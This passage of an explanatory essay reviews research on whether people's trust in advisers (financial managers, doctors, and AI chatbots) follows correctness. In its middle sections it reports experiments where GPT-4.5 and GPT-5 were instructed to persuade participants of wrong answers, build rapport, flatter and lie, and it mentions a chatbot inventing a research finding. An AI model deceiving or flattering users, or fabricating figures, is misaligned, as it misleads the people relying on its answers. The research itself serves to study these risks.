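If the second manager charged nothing, a client with a *τ* of 0.6 would feel more anxious with that manager and put only 36% into shares. Moving would bring the client a gain worth 1.08% of wealth, compared with 1.25% from staying. The client therefore keeps paying 1% for a service that someone else offers free, despite understanding both the fee and the returns.

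The fee formula does not contain *a*. Managers can charge a fee because clients trust one of them more than the other. If clients felt equally calm with both, *θ* would be 0 and competition would drive the fee to zero, however trusting the clients were.

Gennaioli and colleagues assume that trust is unrelated to returns, so their model can't be evidence for that claim. But it does explain how managers could keep clients while trailing the market. *Trust and Delegated Investing*, a laboratory experiment by Weber, Germann and Loos, supports this mechanism. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. As investors, they then took substantially more risk with managers who had given back more, even when those managers cost more. Giving money back is a sign of fairness but little evidence of investment skill.

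### Why managers pander

So far, the clients have known what each asset would earn. Gennaioli and colleagues next suppose that clients chase whatever has recently done well. The fee for each asset and the amount clients invest in it now both depend on the return they expect from it. The manager's profit is the fee times the amount invested, so it rises with the square of the expected return.

Suppose two assets are equally risky, and the fashionable one will earn 4% more than the bank while the neglected one will earn 6% more. Clients instead expect the fashionable asset to earn 8% more and the neglected one 4% more. The manager's profit is proportional to the sum of the squares of the extra returns clients expect, which is 64 + 16 = 80. If clients knew the true returns, it would be 16 + 36 = 52, so the manager earns 54% more when they keep their mistaken beliefs. Those beliefs also lead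 clients to put twice as much into the fashionable asset as into the neglected one, instead of two-thirds as much.

Concern for reputation should restrain pandering, since a manager who buys the neglected asset will have better results to show later. Gennaioli and colleagues test this by adding a second period to their model. When clients trust both managers equally, there is no equilibrium in which both pander, because fees are zero anyway and a manager who refuses to pander gives up no profit and may gain a reputation for skill. When clients are so attached to their manager that they would never switch, both managers pander if they are impatient enough or if returns reveal little enough about skill. The general case in between was too hard to solve, but a simplified version gave similar conditions. Strong personal trust can therefore weaken the restraint that a track record places on managers,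 and Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence. Gennaioli and colleagues cite the technology bubble in the United States, when even fund managers known for buying cheap shares moved towards technology stocks.

### What advisers told mystery clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to meet financial advisers and present them with different portfolios. Some portfolios chased recent returns, a mistake from which advisers can profit. Others earned advisers little. One of these held stock in the client's employer, which is risky because the client could lose both job and savings if the company fails. Another held index funds with very low fees, which is roughly standard textbook advice.

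The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

Pandering to clients' beliefs explains only part of this, since an adviser who wanted to please a client with index funds would have praised the funds. These advisers agreed or disagreed with clients depending on which earned the advisers more money, so a client could not have judged the advice by whether the adviser was willing to disagree. Knowing how the adviser earned money would have been more useful.

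Removing the conflict of interest may not be enough either. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a large field study in which investors ignored unbiased advice.

### Whether the clients are mistaken

In the model, clients are better off with a manager than without one, but only if relief from anxiety counts as a real benefit. (Shleifer had co-founded a money management firm, and Vishny still owned part of it when the article appeared.) Gennaioli and colleagues concede that clients' confidence in a manager may be partly an illusion. They argue that clients could still gain in that case, but don't analyze it fully.

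It is possible to work out how much illusion a client can afford. Let *a*\* be the cost that the client would put on risk if fully informed, while trust lowers the felt cost to *a*. The client invests according to *a* but bears risk at the cost *a*\*, so the true gain over the bank is

(*R* − *f*)²/(*aσ*) × (1 − *a*\*/(2*a*))

This is positive as long as *a*\* is less than twice *a*. The client in the example, with an *a* of 2.5, would still gain if the informed figure were 4. They would hold too many shares, 50% of their wealth instead of 31%, but would be better off than with none. If the informed figure were above 5, they would be better off keeping all their money in the bank.

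Comparison with the bank favors the adviser, though, because the same client would do better still by holding an index fund without paying an adviser. The model rules that out by assuming that the anxiety of investing alone is infinite. Real people are less anxious than that, but there is some evidence that advice does lead them to take more risk. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study by Chalmers and Reuter which found that, among people whose characteristics made them likely to use an adviser, those who did use one held portfolios that moved about 4 percentage points more for every 10% that the market rose or fell.

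However, in testimony to the US Department of Labor, Reuter (2015) also reported that advice from advisers with a conflict of interest was associated with significantly lower returns after fees and adjustment for risk. The two findings are compatible because Gennaioli and colleagues credit advisers with helping clients earn the reward for bearing more risk, which the adjustment removes. Whether a client gains overall depends on what they would have done without an adviser. Costly advice may be well worth paying for if the client would otherwise have kept everything in cash, but an adviser has much less to offer someone whose employer would have put their pension into a cheap, diversified fund.

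### Trust and health

Gennaioli and colleagues compare money managers with doctors, whom patients trust even when the advice is routine and another doctor would have given the same. Medical researchers can measure outcomes through patients' own reports and through physical tests such as blood samples. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies, with 34,817 participants in total, that related patients' trust in a doctor, nurse or other professional to some outcome. It included only studies that used an established trust questionnaire. The overall correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, but it varied greatly with the kind of outcome.

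| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's satisfaction | 15 | 0.57 |
| Patient's reported quality of life | 5 | 0.18 |
| Patient's reported health behaviour, such as taking medicine | 21 | 0.14 |
| Patient's reported symptoms (higher means fewer or milder) | 13 | 0.13 |
| Ratings by a professional | 2 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure and blood sugar | 15 | −0.02 (not significant) |

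Patients who trust their doctors are more satisfied, but their test results are no better on average. The confidence interval for the correlation between trust and these objective measures runs from −0.08 to 0.03, so any positive correlation is probably very small.

Even the patients' own reports are weak evidence that trust improves health. Most studies did not report whether they measured trust before the outcome, so patients may have trusted the doctor because they already felt better. Patients who rate everything highly will also report high trust and high satisfaction. Only four studies specified that they measured trust first, and their pooled correlation was similar, at 0.23, but the confidence interval included zero. Better-conducted studies also tended to find smaller correlations, although this trend was not quite significant.

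The objective results could hide a real benefit of trust, because people with a serious chronic illness see their doctors often and may come to trust them more, but also have worse test results. The studies also took place in health care settings, so they would have missed people whose distrust kept them away. *Meeting the challenges of the 21st century*, which draws on a review of half a century of research, reports that lack of trust leads people to delay seeking care and getting vaccinated. These people resemble the investor who is too anxious to take money out of the bank.

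Patients who see a doctor still have to act on the advice. The review *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship* cites evidence that patients who trust their doctor keep to their treatment better. A less accurate doctor could therefore do more good if more patients follow the advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that one doctor gives the right advice to 90 patients in 100 and 60% of them follow it, while another is right for 85 and 75% follow. The first doctor's right advice helps 54 patients and the second's helps about 64. More of the second doctor's patients also follow wrong advice, about 11 compared with 6. If wrong advice does as much harm as right advice does good, the second doctor's net benefit is still larger, at 52.5 compared with 48. A correlation of 0.14 suggests that real differences in adherence are smaller than in this example.

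Patients may also value attention, which could explain some of their satisfaction, but none of the correlations isolates its effect. Birkhäuer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 13 randomised trials that found a significant association between the patient-clinician relationship and health outcomes. Random assignment makes it less likely that differences between sicker and healthier patients explain the result.

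These studies measured how patients fared and what they did, not whether the doctor's diagnosis was right. They are therefore better evidence about the benefits of trust than about whether trust follows correctness.

### An adviser whom an AI corrects

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) did vary the adviser's mistakes, in an experiment on academic advising. The 157 participants each played a student choosing courses with a human adviser. They followed the conversation through screenshots and could not check the rules themselves. In some versions the student's choices were valid, and in others the student picked an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. The adviser then found the mistake by consulting a rule book or by asking an AI assistant to check, or the assistant was monitoring automatically and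 flagged it. Every version ended with a valid schedule, and the AI was never wrong.

Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| Who checks the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI, when the adviser asks | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Trust in the adviser followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 100, trust in an adviser who worked alone was 85 without a mistake and 64 with one. When the adviser called on the AI, trust was 83 without a mistake and 67 with one. A mistake lowered ratings of the adviser's expertise most, but it also lowered ratings of integrity and benevolence, even though overlooking a course rule is little evidence of ill will.

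Participants who had seen the AI catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than participants who had seen no mistake. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a pair fell on two of three questions, though less clearly than ratings of the adviser alone. Ratings of the adviser seem to have fallen least when the AI monitored automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

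Every final schedule was valid, so the ratings would have been equal if trust had depended only on whether the final advice was correct. Participants judged how the adviser performed along the way, which is sensible for a student who may come back next semester. However, only the students who encountered a mistake had a course choice rejected, so some of the lower ratings may reflect annoyance at the rejection. Kim and colleagues did not include an adviser who spotted the invalid course at once.

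### Someone to answer for the advice

Kim and colleagues conclude that participants held the human adviser responsible for the outcome, even when the AI had done the checking. They inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask participants who was responsible. A simpler explanation is that participants learned something new about the adviser from the mistake, but learned little from a single successful check by software they already expected to know the rules. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that participants may have seen the AI's part as procedural.

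Accountability is a good reason to trust a professional. The client can ask for an explanation, complain to a regulator or professional body, or sue. This prospect makes advisers more careful, so even someone who cares only about correctness can value accountability as a way of getting right answers. But accountability also gives the client a remedy after a failure, because someone has to explain what went wrong, put it right or pay for it. The remedy is useful only when the advice was wrong, so its value doesn't come from the advice being right. Given two doctors with the same error rate, a patient therefore has reason to prefer the one who will answer for mistakes.

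Accountability works best for failures that people can detect. Gennaioli and colleagues think that US securities laws have largely freed mutual fund investors from the fear of theft. A client whose adviser encouraged a fashionable fund is less protected, because ordinary market swings can hide the cost of bad advice for years. Reuter proposed changing advisers' incentives, and concluded that regulation to reduce conflicted advice would probably raise people's retirement account balances.

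Like the students, clients may punish an adviser for an obvious mistake even when the adviser corrects it. An adviser who had found the same mistake before the meeting, or hidden it, would probably have kept clients' trust. Professionals therefore have some reason to correct mistakes out of clients' sight, which leaves clients with less evidence about whom to trust.

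## AI advisers that give only wrong answers

Researchers can control how often an AI adviser is right, which they can't do with a doctor or a financial adviser. With a few lines of instructions, they can make a chatbot defend the right answer to every question, or the wrong one, and then see whether people trust it more when it is right.

Earlier experiments on computer advice suggested that trust would follow accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people relied more on a system described as more accurate. Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy*, found the same for systems that people had observed to be more accurate. But the advice in these experiments had a fixed form, such as a single recommendation, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its answer and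 reply to objections.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people talked to such an adviser. A session went like this:

1. The participant answers 30 questions, each with two options, and says how sure they are of each answer on a scale from 0 to 100%. Most of the questions are about physics, probability and logic.
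2. The experimenters' software picks four questions on which the participant was very sure, two answered correctly and two incorrectly.
3. The participant discusses each of the four with the adviser for up to five minutes and answers it again. Depending on the condition, the adviser defends the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agrees with the participant's first answer on two of the four.
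4. In conditions with feedback, the participant learns the right answer after each conversation.
5. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always disagrees with the participant, and the experimenters record whether the participant switches to the adviser's answer.

One question asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of students in a preliminary test got this right. Across all 30 questions, the students were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

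The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. It was instructed to persuade the participant of the assigned answer and to build rapport, and it was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and condition | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Never right |
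|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct participants, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct participants, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: the same, bare answer only, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: the same, bare answer only, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

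### Wrong four times in a row

The 123 students in the first experiment received feedback, and their last question was one they had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. They relied more on advisers with better records, although only the difference between the always-right and never-right advisers was statistically significant. Some would have switched answers without any good reason, because unsure people change their minds easily. Jones and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a participant with confidence *c* switches by chance (1 − *c*)/2 of the time, or about 40% here. Students still switched clearly more often than that when the advice came from the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row.

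A simple calculation shows how much those four errors ought to matter. Suppose a participant starts with no idea how accurate the adviser is and treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. The chance that its next answer is right is then

(right answers so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2)

This gives the adviser with a perfect record a 5/6 chance of being right, the mixed one 1/2 and the one that has never been right 1/6. A confidence of 21% corresponds to a chance of about 60% that the participant's own answer is correct. If the adviser disagrees, and their mistakes are independent, this chance falls to 23% with the first adviser, stays at 60% with the second and rises to 88% with the third. The participant should therefore switch only when the adviser with the perfect record disagrees. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always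 right, since the participant can choose the other option.

Most students switched to the adviser's answer for all three advisers, and they may have had good reason to. People who use chatbots may already have a good opinion of them. Someone whose earlier experience was equivalent to nine right answers and one wrong would still give the adviser a 62.5% chance of being right after four errors in a row, which would just barely justify switching. The adviser also gave reasons, which could be worth believing regardless of its record. The conversations made the students much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

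In the second experiment, another 128 students did the same without feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. An adviser that had defended four wrong answers persuaded 89% of students, compared with 90% for one that had defended four right answers. Reliance also didn't rise or fall from one conversation to the next.

Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would notice a bad adviser even without feedback, as participants had in studies by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung. But Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could use an adviser's agreement with them as a clue. Jones and colleagues' design removed that clue, because participants had been right about exactly two of the four questions and every adviser agreed with them on two. Participants also did not know much about these questions, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were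 wrong. The experiment may therefore understate what people could learn about an adviser on subjects they know well.

### Losing a correct belief

The first two experiments took place at different times and tested people on questions where they had little to lose by switching answers. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Confidence in those answers averaged 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct.

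The results again depended on feedback. With feedback, the never-right adviser persuaded 21% of participants in conversation, which was not significantly above chance, while the always-right adviser persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the never-right adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right adviser 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Conversations persuaded more people than bare answers did, but the effect of the adviser's record did not differ reliably between the two. There was therefore no firm evidence that conversation helped a good adviser earn more trust than its record alone would have earned. Participants may have judged the adviser by its record, much as they would judge a gauge.

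The participants who relied most sensibly on the adviser's record were also harmed most by doing so. After four confirmed successes, two-thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Similarly, in the first experiment, the adviser that had always been right before persuaded 96% of participants when its fifth answer was false. Good feedback on an adviser's record shows how far to trust the adviser in general, but it can't show that a particular answer is an exception.

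Jones and colleagues expected people to begin cautiously and rely on the adviser more as it proved reliable. Instead, people relied on it heavily from the first question, and the researchers concluded that trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well, because the always-right adviser persuaded far more people when feedback had confirmed its answers than when it had not (67% against 38%). People seem to start with a lot of trust, but confirmed successes may still add to it when the advice contradicts a firm belief.

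### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the advisers were GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and some of the participants, who were adults recruited online in the United States instead of students. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and their adviser had been right on either two or all four of the earlier questions. Human advisers got the same instructions as the AI, including an assigned answer. On 48% of questions, this differed from the answer they had first given themselves.

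Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, before it had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and human advisers persuaded 50%.

A record of correct answers made only the AI more persuasive. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish. Participants had noticed how often the human advisers were wrong, but did not rate the accurate ones as more reliable.

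Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, so the results don't show that people trust AI more because it is AI. Of those with a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI, and this belief made no reliable difference to whether they switched. The AI also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers did, and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The human advisers were amateurs arguing about physics, and a comparison with physicists might have come out differently. In 35% of the conversations where the human advisers were defending the right answer, they still said something false in support of it. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback could confirm such an adviser's answer even when the explanation gave the listener good reason to doubt the adviser's understanding.

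### True claims and false ones

If false arguments were less convincing than true ones, people could protect themselves from a bad adviser without knowing its record. The first two experiments gave some evidence of this. On the first question, before the adviser had a record, true answers persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 57% for false answers.

The advantage of true claims depended on what the participant already believed. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when the participant was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more when the participant was 50% confident. Most of this difference came from confident participants who were right, because they became harder to mislead. True claims had no such advantage when participants saw only bare answers, so conversation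 seems to have given them something to test against what they knew.

Some false positions are also hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the participant has to say when it was half its final size. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for day 5. Across the experiments, AI advisers abandoned 8% of the false positions assigned to them and almost none of the true ones. When Jones and colleagues exclude the conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall advantage of true claims falls just short of statistical significance, though it still depends on confidence. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so people may lose this protection against false advice with more capable or more obedient models.

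Participants who resisted a false claim did not then distrust the adviser. In the second experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 53% of the time on the first four questions, compared with 83% for the one that was always right, because its claims were false and participants had firm opinions. On the last question, where participants were unsure, they followed both advisers equally. They may have felt certain enough to keep their earlier answers, but not to conclude from the disagreement that the adviser was bad. True claims had almost no advantage when participants were unsure, which is when people mostly ask for advice.

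### Error or deception

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. Those in the first experiment judged its accuracy well, rating how often it had said something incorrect at 3.0 for the always-right adviser, 4.6 for the half-right one and 5.6 for the never-right one. They also said they would be less likely to follow the never-right adviser in a real situation (2.5, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one), yet 61% of those who had the never-right adviser had just followed it. The ratings came after feedback on the fifth question, so some participants may have lowered their opinion of the adviser only after following it once more.

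This cannot explain the second experiment, in which participants received no feedback. They still said that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the other two, although they had relied on all three equally. As with Sah and colleagues' participants, a questionnaire alone would have made people seem more discerning than they were.

Participants were much worse at judging why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the never-right adviser 5.7 for making honest errors and 5.9 for deliberately arguing for wrong answers. It was in fact doing so deliberately, and there was some evidence for this in its record. An adviser that guessed would be wrong four times in a row only once in 16 attempts, and one that was usually right would do this far less often, unless it shared the misconceptions the questions were meant to exploit.

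Someone whose adviser lacks ability can limit it to easier questions or ask it to check its work. Neither precaution helps against an adviser with bad intentions, which may answer easy questions accurately in order to mislead on important ones. Participants learned from feedback how often the adviser was right, but little about its motive.

### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing for a correct answer. Each had five short conversations in a single session, but people who use a chatbot for months may notice much more. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. Calibration with feedback appeared again in the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and older adults. That experiment had no condition without feedback, however, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students using one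 model.

The adviser was also trying to persuade people, whereas ordinary chatbots make mistakes inadvertently. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to inadvertent errors. Persuasion rates were far higher here than in most comparable research, partly because the adviser always disagreed on the question that counted and participants in two experiments were unsure of their answers. Flattery was also associated with successful persuasion, which complicates any explanation based on the quality of the arguments. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often people follow bad advice in daily life. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since the same persuasive adviser lost influence only when feedback exposed its errors.

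### Advice that is wrong at random

A chatbot that gives some right and some wrong answers, with nothing to show which is which, is more realistic than an adviser that is always wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this mixed case in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

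In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT whenever they wished, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

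Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a task to a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. But the experiment recorded answers, so scrutiny has to be inferred from them. Unlike in a judge-adviser experiment, participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so some who appeared to follow a faulty answer would have given it anyway. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's faulty answer was the mistake the puzzles were designed to produce.

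Accuracy gives a better idea of the chatbot's effect. Participants working alone were right 45.8% of the time. Those with access to the chatbot were right on 71.0% of the puzzles where it was accurate and 31.5% of those where it was faulty, counting puzzles on which they did not consult it. If the two kinds of puzzle are equally common, this averages 51%, so people did slightly better with an adviser that was wrong half the time than with no adviser. Let *q* be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. If people's behaviour stays the same, access helps when

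31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5)*q* > 45.8

that is, when *q* is above about 36%. Surrender can raise the number of right answers when people are poor at the task themselves. Its cost shows up elsewhere, in people's sense of how much they know. Participants with access to the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall noticeably when they happened to receive more faulty advice.

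A later experiment with 450 people added feedback after each puzzle and payment for correct answers. Participants who received both rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. This improvement differs from the one in Jones and colleagues' experiments because the chatbot's errors were random. Participants could not tell from its record whether the next answer would be right, so they had to examine the answers themselves. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so either could have caused the change.

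The benefit of having the chatbot also disappeared. In the control group, participants were right 49.6% of the time when they had access to it and 42.4% of the time on a puzzle without it. With payment and feedback, the figures were 63.3% and 64.2%. The chatbot was right only half the time, so it could do little to help people who were trying hard and could solve most of the puzzles themselves.

### Giving up "I don't know"

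Both sets of experiments required an answer, but in life people can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI adviser changes how often people do so. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, answered them wrongly almost every time.

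In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three more experiments also scored correctness. Without payment, people were right on 27.5% of the questions when working alone and 9.2% with the AI. Only one experiment recorded confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

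Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. The result was much the same when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines.

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for declining. Among participants with the AI, those who were paid asked for advice less often where asking was optional and were right more often than those who were unpaid, but they still rarely declined. In the fourth of the five experiments, where a reminder of the payment rule came with every question, paid participants with the AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents a question. Paid participants without the AI got 27%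 right, declined 41% and lost about half a cent a question.

Marcoccia and colleagues correctly note that the tool was unreliable, and argue that this reliance therefore cannot have been sensible delegation. But whether it was sensible depends on what participants could know. They were not warned that the questions had been selected to defeat the model, and they were not shown its name. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three leading models, all three failed on one question but were frequently right about the other five. Someone who had used one of those models for film trivia would have had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments show how completely people can depend on an AI that sounds knowledgeable, but not that they would depend on it as much after seeing it fail.

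Capraro told IBM's publication IBM Think that participants' behaviour looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than like weighing a second opinion. He contrasted it with human advice, where people usually move only part of the way towards the adviser. The contrast is only suggestive, because no one in these experiments received advice from a person, and someone who doesn't know a cartoon turtle's colour cannot move part of the way towards "green". The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues is a more direct comparison, although its human advisers were not experts.

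### When trust follows correctness

These experiments support the claim that trust does not follow correctness, but only for people who cannot find out whether the advice was right. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants relied about equally on advisers that were always right and advisers that were never right. They did not prefer the worse adviser, but the person or system they trusted most would have been the most accurate one only by luck.

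Trust followed the adviser's record when participants learned the right answer at once, from a source they had no reason to doubt, and when the adviser's errors were frequent enough to notice. These conditions are easy to arrange in a laboratory, but outside it, as Jones and colleagues note, the results of advice about money, diet or a career may come late and depend on many other things, and some questions never get a settled answer. Without feedback, being sure of a correct answer helped people reject false claims but did not lead them to rely less on the adviser that made those claims.

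Better AI systems make one of these conditions harder to meet. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who checks every answer will find, on average, only one mistake in every 20 answers, and will reasonably come to trust it a great deal. The user will then accept nearly all of its wrong answers too, unless something flags them beforehand.

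## Chatbots that sound fluent or certain

Users who cannot check an answer may judge it by how well it reads and how certain it sounds. These can be useful signs of ability in human advisers, because people who know little about a subject often struggle to talk about it. But chatbots can write smoothly about almost anything, including things they have got wrong.

Sounding fluent or certain is evidence that an answer is right only if it happens more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Goldman applies the same test to a second expert's agreement. Suppose a student who is right half the time writes fluently in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A fluent answer from this student is right 75% of the time. If a chatbot is also right half the time but writes fluently in 99% of both its right and its wrong answers, its fluent answers are right only half the time.

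### Fluent answers

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The tie suggests that users did care about correctness, but that good writing made up for the errors. If fluency raised the ratings and errors had no effect, the eloquent system would have scored higher. Assuming the two effects simply add up, the equal ratings suggest that errors lowered the ratings by about as much as fluency raised them.

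An average credibility rating can also hide two groups: people who noticed the errors and rated the system lower, and people who missed them. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that research on chatbot errors often treats as one: recognising that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and using it in a decision. A credibility rating is mainly relevant to whether people recognise that an answer may be wrong.

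Language style affected how credible people found chatbots before today's chatbots existed. In *Chatbots language design* (2021), participants compared parallel replies to tourists, which they believed a chatbot had written, and rated each for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. The replies' linguistic features predicted these ratings better than did differences between the participants or between the people who had actually written the replies.

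Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people use a mock health assistant that gave false information, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy (Digital Trends, *AI chatbots can mislead you*). One version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. People trusted the conversational version more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports the researchers' explanation that people usually assume machines lack human intuition, and that conversation weakens this assumption. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the conversational version's friendliness may have mattered as much as its wording.

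Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a button for checking the claims. Seeing the button had almost no effect on trust, but people who used it came to trust the chatbot much less. When participants were free to choose, exactly half checked the claims. A warning next to a fluent answer may therefore have little effect unless it gets people to look at the evidence.

Precise detail can mislead in the same way as fluency. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude to summarise a paper he co-wrote about poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Memory was not part of the study, and Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his. A person who quotes a figure like 27% has usually read it somewhere, but a language model can produce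 one as easily as a vague phrase. This is one anecdote, so it cannot show how often such inventions occur.

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. The invented figure illustrates this well, because a careful reader who is usually suspicious of vagueness would have been more inclined to believe the false claim.

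### Confidence that observers supply

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that how confident an adviser seems affects whether people ask for its advice. But AI systems often don't state their confidence, so people have to guess it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) examines how people make that guess.

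In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants looked at pairs of noisy images and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed in each choice. The same statistical rules generated both sets of choices and response times, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also considered the robot more trustworthy. The difference in confidence ratings persisted even though participants received a score every 11 trials for how closely their ratings matched the person's or robot's confidence.

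Colombatto and Fleming's participants attributed more confidence to choices that were fast or correct and, among correct choices, to easy ones. These cues do go with confidence in people. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer likewise says that listeners take a furrowed brow or a slow answer as a sign that someone may be unsure, and that AI offers fewer such cues. The participants relied on speed slightly more when judging the robot than when judging the person. This could mislead them with a chatbot, whose reply may be slow only because the server is busy.

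Colombatto and Fleming also found the difference between AI and human agents when they called the machine a "computer algorithm", and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. On the population questions, observers did not see correct answers as more confident overall than incorrect ones, perhaps because they often did not know the answers themselves. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, the study found no significant difference between AI and human agents.

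The last experiment traced the effect to what people already believed about an agent's ability. Participants watched two algorithms make choices and learned after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The feedback then stopped and both algorithms were right 65% of the time, but participants still thought the one that had been more accurate earlier was more confident.

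Carrying over an adviser's record is sensible when nobody has announced a change. But some of the confidence people see in an adviser then comes from their own opinion of it. Someone who expects AI to be accurate will find it confident, and may then treat that confidence as further evidence of accuracy, even though the impression came from their own expectation.

Colombatto and Fleming also let 52 people revise their choices after seeing those of an algorithm or another person. When the advice contradicted their choice, participants were more willing to switch if it came from the algorithm, although the same procedure determined the accuracy of both advisers. None of these agents wrote any text, so the experiments concern the expectations people have of an AI system's answer before they read its wording.

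### Two gaps between the model and the reader

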